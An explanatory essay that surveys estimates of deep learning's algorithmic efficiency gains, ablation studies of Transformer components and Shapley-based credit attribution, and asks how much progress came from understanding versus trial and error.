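# How much of deep learning's algorithmic progress came from understanding, and how much from trial and error

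## What algorithmic progress is, and what it means to say that understanding produced it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds neural networks, programs that learn a skill by adjusting themselves to examples. Most systems that now write text, translate or recognise pictures use it. Training a neural network takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and over the past decade researchers have kept finding ways to get the same result with less. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a network to a fixed level of performance. By most estimates, that computation falls several-fold every year.

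Researchers sometimes achieved these savings by using reasoning or measurements to identify a change, then finding that it worked. Often they tried many changes and kept the best. People in the field disagree sharply about how much of the progress came from each approach, partly because they mean different things by "understanding".

### Networks and how they train

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers (the *weights*, or *parameters*), adds up the results and applies a simple function, the *activation function*, to each sum. The resulting list is the input to the next layer.

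To train a network, researchers need a score for how wrong it is, and this score is the *loss*. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the word that in fact came next. *Gradient descent* brings the loss down. For a batch of examples, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and does this again with the next batch. In symbols,

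θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope (the gradient) and η for the size of the step, or *learning rate*. An *optimiser* is a particular recipe for turning gradients into steps. The learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers are *hyperparameters*, numbers that people choose and training leaves alone.

Two network designs, or *architectures*, matter most in the history of language models. A *recurrent network* reads a text one word at a time and updates a running memory at each word. Its best-known form, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has gates that control what enters and leaves the memory. The *Transformer*, which dates from 2017, processes a whole passage together. For each word, it computes how relevant the other available words are and mixes in information from them in those proportions. This operation is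 called *attention*. A Transformer can therefore use a word at the top of a page directly when processing one at the bottom, whereas a recurrent network has to carry the same information through hundreds of updates.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that anyone who trains a network can write down its architecture, data, objective and update rule, and can record every weight at every step. It argues that networks are still hard to understand because their parts interact in complex ways that nobody can yet calculate in general. A researcher can therefore improve a network and know exactly what she changed without knowing why it helped.

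### Counting the savings

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The level of performance can be a loss or a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. AlexNet, a 2012 network, had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. The paper counted the FLOP needed to train later networks to that level.

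In a hypothetical example, a laboratory trains a Transformer with 10²² FLOP and reaches a loss of 2.5. A year later, with a new optimiser, it reaches the same loss with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The new optimiser's *compute-equivalent gain* is 2×, because the old method needs twice the training compute to match it. If the laboratory uses the full 10²² FLOP with the new optimiser, its *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain) is 2 × 10²² FLOP, and it reaches the loss that the old method would have reached with that much compute.

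Hernandez and Brown explain effective compute by asking how much more efficient it is to train today's models than to match them by scaling up old ones with more compute, parameters and data but no new ideas. For the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, they multiplied a 300,000× rise in training compute by a 25× gain in efficiency and got a 7.5-million× rise in effective compute.

The laboratory in the example compared two methods at the same loss. Often researchers instead have two models trained with the same compute, one better than the other, and have to estimate how much extra compute would produce the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how. Researchers train one model with compute C by the old method and another with the same C and the improvement added, then measure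 the performance of both. They estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the improved model, and the gain is C′/C. Davidson and colleagues chose this measure because points on a mathematics test and points on a general-knowledge quiz are hard to compare directly. They also warn that a 5× gain on one benchmark may help less overall than five times the compute, which tends to help on everything.

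The third step is to estimate the performance of a model that nobody has trained. For this, researchers use a *scaling law*, a fitted formula, usually a power law, that gives a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−0.1, where C is training compute (the exponent is again an invented figure). Then ten times the compute cuts that part by about a fifth, and halving it takes 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand, times the compute. At a fixed budget, a 2× gain in efficiency lowers it by only about 7%, so small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. The formula also has to describe models that are *compute-optimal*, meaning that the split between model size and amount of data gives the lowest loss for the compute spent, because almost any new method looks good against a badly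 balanced old model.

In the simplest picture, a better method shifts the curve of capability against training compute to the left by a fixed factor. Such a gain is *scale-invariant*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this picture in a 2026 post. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an equivalent test, which is whether the method adds the same amount of capability at every training budget. A *scale-dependent* gain changes with the budget, usually growing as the budget grows. It might be 2× for a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and 8× for one trained with 10²⁴.

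For this reason Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single multiplier with a function. If the new method needs C/f(C) to match what the old one does with C, then f(C) is the gain at that compute. When f is constant, comparisons at equal loss and at equal compute agree. When it isn't, they can give different numbers for the same invention, because the first measures the gain at the old method's budget C and the second at the larger C′. Gundlach and colleagues also count the architecture, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the division of compute between parameters and data as part of the algorithm.

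Researchers measure what one component contributes by running an *ablation*, in which they remove the component or put its predecessor back, train again, and measure how much worse the result is. Gains multiply, so dividing a total gain among several components requires logarithms. If one change gives 2× and another 8×, together they give 16×, or four doublings. The first change supplies one doubling and the second supplies three, so their *log shares* are 25% and 75%.

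Most estimates of total algorithmic progress don't use ablations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual method as the one economists use for productivity. Economists attribute to productivity the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain, and AI researchers attribute to algorithms the growth in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. This remainder includes everything that made training more efficient, including better data, which is why the Epoch AI post calls "algorithmic progress" probably a bit of a misnomer and prefers "software progress". The remainder also doesn't show how people found the improvements it includes.

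### Four ways to arrive at an improvement

Whether understanding produced an innovation depends on what its inventors knew when they chose it. Four labels cover most cases.

An innovation is *derived* if an argument or calculation singled it out before anyone tested it. For example, a researcher might calculate that the numbers passing through her network double in size at every layer, so that after thirty layers they are a billion times too large. She works out which starting weights would keep their size steady, and only then trains the network.

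A change is *diagnosed* if someone measured a fault in a network's behaviour and designed the change to remove it. For example, an engineer might record the output of every unit during training, find that a third of the units in the upper layers output zero for every input, trace this to a flat stretch in the activation function, and replace the function with one that has no flat stretch.

A *fitted* innovation rests on a regularity across many training runs. For example, a team might train sixty small networks of various depths, find that the best learning rate plotted against depth falls on a line, and extend that line to choose the learning rate for a far deeper network. The team can do this without knowing why the points fall on a line.

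An innovation is *searched* if people found it by trying candidates and keeping the best, with no prior reason strong enough to single it out. For example, a group might try forty activation functions in the same model and publish the one that performs best.

Understanding in the narrow sense covers derived and diagnosed innovations. Whether it should also cover fitted ones is disputed, and the answer can change the final tally considerably. In an interview that the AI company Imbue published alongside the paper by Simon and colleagues, Simon described the fitting of such relationships inside large laboratories as an early form of theory, saying that once an exponent on a plot comes out near two, a theorist can often find out why it is two. The paper compares scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were correct and useful long before Newton explained them. But a fit supplies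 no mechanism and gives little warning of where it will stop holding. Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why loss falls as a power law, or can predict the exponents in realistic settings from the data and architecture alone.

Many innovations come from both understanding and trial and error. Suppose an engineer knows that some units in his network are dead because their activation function has a flat stretch. Many functions have no flat stretch, so he tries twenty of them and keeps the best. He used understanding to narrow the options and trial and error to choose among them.

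Timing creates a second kind of overlap, as with the *linear scaling rule*. If a team doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps, the network follows nearly the same path through training, so the team can adapt a learning rate that works at one batch size to another. Simon and colleagues describe this as a rule of thumb that theorists later clarified by treating gradient descent as an approximation to a continuous random process, whose equations predict the rule. In 2022 Malladi and colleagues extended the argument to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step for each weight separately, and concluded that for these the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. The original rule still counts as fitted, because the later explanation doesn't change how people found it, but the square-root version has a much stronger claim to count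 as derived. Simon and colleagues compare this pattern to the history of flight, where trial and error produced aeroplanes, which prompted a theory of aerodynamics, which then led to better aeroplanes.

Applying the labels requires reconstructing the order of events, which the published paper records imperfectly. When Hernandez and Brown tried to identify the ideas behind the efficiency gains in image recognition, they noted that the inventors whose accounts they relied on have an incentive to emphasise novelty. Researchers may have a similar incentive to open a paper with a derivation that they worked out after the experiment had succeeded. The inventors' later recollections and the history of drafts, where they survive, are often better evidence than the paper's introduction.

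### Why the question is asked

Much of the argument goes back to Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that depend on their designers' knowledge. In chess and Go, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that building in such knowledge helps at first, but that the gains level off and the knowledge even hinders further progress.

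Sutton's "bitter lesson" warns against relying on knowledge of the *domain*, such as chess or phonemes, which is different from knowledge of how networks learn. Many people have nonetheless taken it as a case against trying to understand networks at all, and Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists it among the objections that researchers in his area meet. Sutton says very little in the essay about how to find the general methods he recommends. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a hard reading, on which scale is all you need, from a soft one, on which approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. On the soft reading, people still have to discover which methods scale.

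The question is more practical for researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. Many of them aim to make AI safer, but critics ask whether they are speeding up its development instead. The post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argues that there are reasons to keep even this research private, but grants that other reasons may outweigh them.

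In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, an April 2023 forum post, one participant replied that interpretability would have to be unusually good for capabilities to justify secrecy, and that the record doesn't bear this out. Another thought that understanding a network helps people control it and improve it about equally, though the tools of the time were too weak to help much with either. The first reply depends on the field's history. The more often inspection and theory have led to more efficient training, the more researchers have to fear from publishing, especially as the tools improve. Laboratories and funders face the same uncertainty about this history when they decide how to divide spending between analysis and further experiments.

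One extreme view is that progress has been nearly all trial and error. Simon and colleagues come close to it when they write that people still train networks by methods "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles", although they think this is beginning to change. Potts takes the opposite extreme, writing that "all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave".

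Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Potts counts free-form, ad hoc work that mixes inspection with intuition and heuristic experiment as analysis, while Simon and colleagues contrast trial and error with first principles. A researcher who notices an odd bump in a loss curve, guesses at the cause and tries remedies until the bump goes away is doing analysis by the first standard and trial and error by the second. The rest of the disagreement is about which measurements or calculations, if any, the inventors behind each large gain had made before they settled on their method.

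## How large the measured gains are, and how uncertain

Researchers use two methods to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Some fix a score, find the model that reaches it with the least training compute at each date, and measure how fast that compute falls. Others fit a formula that relates performance to training compute and date, and attribute the improvement that compute doesn't explain to algorithms. The central estimates range from about 1.7× a year for image recognition in the 2010s to 60× a year for recent language models, and most have very wide uncertainty.

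### The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to train image networks to AlexNet's score. They retrained open-source copies of well-known networks, mostly with the settings that came with the code. By 2019 the most efficient one, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute required halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, would have given a gain of 11×.

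EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, achieved its 4.3× gain with 11 times fewer passes, though each one took more than twice as much arithmetic.

The total also depends on choices that have little to do with the quality of the algorithms. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy, close to its final 79.1%, after 62 of its 90 passes. If its inventors had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The learning rate mattered more, because the standard schedule cuts it tenfold after 30 passes and many of the newer networks matched AlexNet on pass 31. Hernandez and Brown made the decline smooth, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2–4× without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

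The choice of score can matter even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how fast the compute needed to reach several levels of accuracy fell, measuring accuracy by how often a network's first guess is right. The compute halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, at 88%. Progress looks slow at a low score because people could have reached that score by scaling up an early network. At a high score, an early network might have needed an astronomical amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic. Hernandez and Brown had worried about this too, but when they repeated their measurement at a higher accuracy, they got nearly the same halving time, 17 months.

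Hernandez and Brown still thought 44× was probably too low. Their measurement starts when a network first reaches a given score, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. They also found faster gains in machine translation, where a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network with 61 times less compute.

### Fitting a formula to many models

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to 124 image-recognition models in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. The coefficient on the year was 0.159 and the coefficient on the logarithm of compute was 0.154, so being published a year later was worth about as much as multiplying the compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. When they refitted the formula to resampled versions of the data, they found that algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.95 months on average, with a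 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to text. They collected more than 400 language models that people had tested on three standard collections of text. About 231 of these came with the details they needed, and the main analysis used at most three from any one publication. Their preferred formula is, in slightly simplified notation,

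L = (A/N^α)·e^(−at) + (B/D^β)·e^(−bt)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the time in years. The first term is the loss that comes from having too small a model, and the second is the loss that comes from having too little data. The numbers a and b measure how fast each term shrinks with the date alone.

One year of progress multiplies the data term by e^(−b), and using x times as much data multiplies it by x^(−β). Setting these equal gives x = e^(b/β), so a year of better methods lowers the term as much as using e^(b/β) times as much data. The same reasoning gives a factor for parameters. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so multiplying the two factors gives the yearly gain in effective compute.

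Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or grew about 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time. They tested around 90 versions of the formula on models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extending Ho and colleagues' estimates from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, a figure that people often quote. The researchers call this a naive extrapolation, and they never saw a gain of even 10,000× in their data. The figure is also very sensitive to the doubling time. Over nine years, a doubling every 8.4 months compounds to about 7,400×, and the ends of the interval for the doubling time compound to about 190× and 17 million×.

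### Laboratories choose how much compute to use

The formula above assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this is hard to believe and can distort the estimate. Laboratories decide how much to spend on training after seeing, in smaller experiments, how good their methods are. So the quality of their methods, which the data don't record, is probably correlated with the recorded scale of training.

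The direction of the error depends on that correlation. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but only the amount of data appears in the formula, so the fitted β is too high. The estimated rate of progress, which depends on b/β, is then too low. But a laboratory with better methods might already be ahead of its competitors with a modest amount of data, and see no reason to use more. If that is the usual pattern, the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill finds it hard to say which is more common.

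He simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, setting the true rate of progress in the use of data at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that these figures depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the scale give β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the rate is about nine times too high, and the doubling time for language models would be about six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill presents this estimate as a first pass and says the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the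 models in their dataset.

A correction that large is hard to reconcile with comparisons that don't use β. Epoch AI's 2026 post compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took about the same training compute and does far better on a general-knowledge test. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2–5× a year, based on how scores on that test rise with compute. The post's author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, nonetheless calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

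### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved from loss to benchmark scores, which are closer to what people want from a model. Benchmarks are hard to use over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

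capability = k·log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b, which is a different quantity from the b in the previous formula, is the quality of the algorithms and data.

To find k, they needed models that differ in size but not in method. They had three such families of four models each, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. But the estimate depends heavily on the family, with the LLaMA 2 models implying about 4× a year and the LLaMA 3.1 models about 20×. The researchers don't know why LLaMA 3.1 is so different. Their full range is 1× to 50×. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×.

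The fastest recent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It measures progress at fixed scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each score, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16× a year, and an average that gives more weight to the scores he trusted most gives about 60×.

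This measures *catch-up*, or how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Progress in the most capable models may be slower. A laboratory that is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, and it can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). The measure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also vary, from 2× a year at one level to about 30,000× at another. The 30,000× line begins with xAI's Grok 3, whose level Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less estimated compute. The author agrees that nobody invented ten times better algorithms in that week. In the comments, a critic argued that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, both trained with a great deal of compute for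 their ability. The author removed both and got 16× and 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. But when asked for a forecast, the critic predicted a fall of about 13× over the following year at one level of the index, which is not very far from the author's overall estimate of 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

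Epoch AI's review of this literature found that published estimates, including their error bars, range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The review's own guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That guess includes the training that follows the main run, which most estimates capture poorly. The review also recalculated the 2024 study's interval with newer data, which widened it to between 1.5× and 64× a year. The table gives the estimates as yearly factors, with doubling times converted where necessary.

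| Estimate | Models | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Fixed score | 1.7× | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | Fitted formula | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language, to 2025 | Fitted formula | 6× | 1–50× |
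| MIRI | Language, 2023–2025 | Fixed score | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Epoch AI | Language, as of 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

The reviewer is somewhat reassured that different approaches all point to rapid progress, but the approaches have a lot in common. Epoch AI's researchers produced four of the six rows, and MIRI's author took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database, so an error in that database could affect several estimates at once. A gain of several-fold a year still seems the most reasonable reading for language models, but the data are too imprecise to tell 3× from 10× with any confidence.

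### What the leftover contains

Even a precise total wouldn't show how people found the improvements. Suppose researchers cut training compute to a third by changing how they set a network's starting weights. They might have worked out the change from theory, or tried two hundred settings and kept one that worked. The losses, model sizes and dates would be the same either way, so the fitted rate would be too. Fixed-score estimates have the same problem, because they record only which model reached the score with the least compute.

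Ho and colleagues also couldn't tell whether models needed less data because the text was better or because the algorithms made better use of it. The Epoch AI post suggests that better data probably supplied most of the gain. It notes that at 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, though their designs are fairly similar. It also attributes some of the apparent yearly progress to a few older inventions whose benefits grow with training compute.

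Some of the leftover is measurement error. When a publication doesn't report enough to count operations directly, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate compute from training time and chip speed, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak. If laboratories have learned to keep their chips busier, this method underestimates the compute behind recent models and makes them look more efficient than they are.

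Researchers have separated out the contributions of a few innovations. Ho and colleagues knew which of their models were Transformers, so they could estimate that architecture's compute-equivalent gain. They put it at 7.2×, about a fifth of the total on a log scale, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. They say their method can't reliably do the same for other innovations. Hernandez and Brown tried to explain their 44× by listing likely causes, including batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. Its inventors had reported a 14× saving at a different level of accuracy. Multiplied by GoogLeNet's 4.3×, that would give 60×, more than the whole 44×. When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalisation from ShuffleNet, one of the later networks, the network failed to learn at all, so they couldn't measure how much the technique had contributed.

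Both fitted studies also estimate what share of the performance improvement came from algorithms. They average how much each factor adds across every possible order of introducing the factors. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated 25–70% for image recognition, and Ho and colleagues estimated 5–40% for language models. These percentages compare the contributions of better methods and larger scale, but they don't distinguish methods found by blind search from methods derived on paper.

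The uncertainty in the total carries over to any share calculated from it. Suppose experiments show that one invention gave an 8× gain, or three doublings. That invention supplied about 40% of the total gain from 2014 to 2023 if the total was 190× (about seven and a half doublings), but 12.5% if it was 17 million× (24 doublings).

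## Gains from single components, measured by removing them

Ablations can show how much compute a single invention saves. Gundlach and colleagues ran them on several standard components of today's Transformers, and each component gave less than a 2× gain.

### From a removed component to a multiplier

They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. For each experiment they swapped one component for an older one and trained the model again on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio meant to be close to compute-optimal. They tried at least three learning rates for each version, since an old component can look bad only because the learning rate suits its successor.

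Gundlach and colleagues then compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A model would have that loss if it always narrowed the next token to about 200 equally likely candidates (e^5.3) from a vocabulary of about 50,000. If the older version needed 1.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3 and the newer one needed 10¹⁵, the compute-equivalent gain is 1.44×.

The comparison uses a single loss threshold, set by the weakest version, so it measures gains only at a level of performance that even the old methods could reach. The result applies at other levels only if the gains are the same at every loss. Gundlach and colleagues argue that they are, because a Transformer with several of the changes reverted improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one.

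They tested position encodings, normalisation, activation functions, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a Transformer needs a *position encoding* to mark where each word stands. The 2017 design added fixed sine waves to the input, while the newer *rotary* encoding rotates the lists of numbers that attention compares, so that the result depends on the distance between two words. The original Transformer normalised (rescaled) its internal numbers after each operation, while most later ones do so before each operation. RMSNorm simplifies the older layer normalisation by not subtracting the average.

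| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Sine waves | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Place of normalisation | After each operation | Before each operation | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Various | Various | Under 1.05× |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW | 1.67× |

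The figure for the optimiser is the least certain. It compares AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With batches of more than 128 examples, SGD performed so badly that the researchers found it nearly impossible to scale. They reduced the gap to 1.67× by using batches of 64 and settings from a 2025 study, which argues that the gap almost disappears with even smaller batches. The measured gain from AdamW therefore depends heavily on how much effort goes into tuning SGD.

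The gain from rotary encoding probably depends on the length of the text. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, and the method's main attraction is that it handles long ones. They also found that papers introducing a method tend to report much larger gains than later papers that include it as one benchmark among several, which is a reason to distrust any total based on inventors' own claims.

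### The separate gains overstate the combined one

If the gains were independent, multiplying them would give the gain from making all the changes together. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by building a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Based on the separate ablations, the modern model should have been 3.55× as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33× as efficient.

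They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains by the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer gives a predicted gain of 21.7×, but they measured 7.9×. Almost all of this shortfall comes from the same four changes, since 3.55/1.33 and 21.7/7.9 are both about 2.7.

They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Ford Model T engine could run much worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who replaced a modern car's engine, gearbox and brakes with Model T parts, one at a time, would measure the effect of the mismatch along with each old part's own weakness. Optimisers are a plausible example. Adam, the method behind AdamW, helps Transformers, but the best LSTMs mostly used plain SGD or another optimiser called RMSProp.

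The size of the shortfall is less certain than its existence. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7× as efficient as the Retro one and 5.9× as efficient as the LSTM. The separate ablations also used a single small model, so 2.7× may be the fairer figure to compare with 3.55×. By that comparison, the combined gain is still smaller than the product of the separate gains, but by much less.

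This is a serious problem for crediting innovations one at a time. The total gain of 7.9× is about 3.0 doublings, but the separate gains add up to 4.4 doublings, or about 150% of the progress. The four changes to the Transformer account for 61% of the total if each is credited with its own ablated gain, but 14% if they are credited only with their joint gain. With the figures from individual runs, the joint share is 56%. The share credited to the LSTM-to-Transformer switch changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and people found that switch in a very different way from the four smaller changes.

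### Adding components to a plain model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added newer components to a plain model instead of removing them from a finished one. They used nanoGPT, a small open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million parameters in one set of experiments and about 110 million in another. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and took the plain model's final loss as the target. A version that reached it in 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2×. If a version never reached the target, they counted how many steps the plain model needed to match that version's best loss.

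Layer normalisation gave a gain of 1.84× in the smaller model and 1.42× in the larger one. Rotary encoding gave 1.87× and 1.35×. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but arranges it so that the chip spends less time moving data. Its gain was close to 1×, as the researchers expected. All three together gave 3.48× in the smaller model and 1.80× in the larger one.

The three components seem to be nearly independent, since multiplying their separate gains gives 3.65× and 1.92×, slightly more than the combined gains. Sanderson and colleagues instead take the combined result as a hint that the components reinforce each other. The Retro Transformer's combined gain was much further from the product of its separate gains. One possible reason for the difference is that only two of Sanderson and colleagues' three components had a measurable effect, and those two act on different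 parts of the network.

Sanderson and colleagues classify these as improvements that help at every scale. They helped in both models, but the gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. Both models trained for the same number of steps, and the larger one would have needed about 600,000 to finish, so the difference may be due more to how far training had progressed than to size.

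Two other techniques made the smaller model worse. *Multi-query attention*, which shares some of the numbers that attention computes, had a gain of 0.67×, and *sparse attention*, which has each word look at only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52×. A gain below 1× means that the plain model reached the same loss with less compute. In the larger model, the gains were 0.93× and 0.96×. Sanderson and colleagues see this as the pattern of a technique that helps only at large scale.

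Two model sizes are weak evidence for that, and neither technique's gain exceeded 1×. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, against 3.54 for the plain model. By the paper's method, a version with a lower loss than the plain model should have a gain of at least 1×, so the 0.96× looks doubtful. Training loss also can't measure the intended benefit of multi-query attention, which was designed to make finished models faster to use. In its inventor's tests, one part of a translation model ran about 12 times faster.

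### Dividing credit that overlaps

The standard answer to overlapping contributions comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is already there. As *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains, the method removes the dependence on order by averaging over every order in which the members could have joined. Applied to algorithms, a component's share is

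φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of components, S is a set of components already in place, v(S) is the logarithm of the gain they give together, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out component i. The bracket on the right is what the component adds to that set. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that set comes before it.

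Shapley shares always add up to the total, which avoids the 150% problem. A component that never changes anything gets nothing, and two that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) notes that this is the only additive rule with these properties. In an example from *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), either of two features alone gives the full performance. Adding them in sequence would give all the credit to whichever came first, while the Shapley value splits it equally.

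A small 2022 experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives all the numbers for a case with two items. He rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, to see how much modern methods would improve it. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) has since turned the exercise into teaching notebooks. The original network had fewer than 10,000 parameters, learned from 7,291 images and misread 5.0% of the test images. Those images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection, and his copy misread 4.09%.

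He then added modern methods one after another. A newer loss function raised the test error to 4.38%, although the network now classified every training image correctly. AdamW brought the error down to 3.59%, and shifting the training images by up to a pixel for variety brought it to 2.19%. Finally he used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, together with a simpler activation function, and the error fell to 1.59%. The loss function did harm when added in this order, but it might not have in another, because the network had begun to memorise its training images and the later steps counteracted that.

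Karpathy also tried more data, with and without the modern methods.

| Test error | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Extra data divided the error by 1.49 with the old methods but by only 1.27 with the modern ones. If we average the logarithms of the improvements over the two orders in which data and methods can be added, the modern methods account for about 73% of the total improvement and the data for about 27%. These shares describe the reduction in error, not savings in compute. The modern recipe took nearly four times as long to train on the small dataset. The test set has only about 2,000 images, so the gap between error rates of 1.59% and 1.25% is eight mistakes.

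The number of versions to train doubles with each added component. Two components need four training runs, but the four changes in the Retro Transformer would need 16 versions, or 48 runs with three learning rates each, and ten changes would need 1,024 versions. Gundlach and colleagues report only a handful of the 16, too few to calculate the shares. Researchers have done such calculations for other purposes. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the idea to changes in hyperparameters, and *SaSi* (2025) uses it to measure how much parts of a system that finds particles in microscope images contribute.

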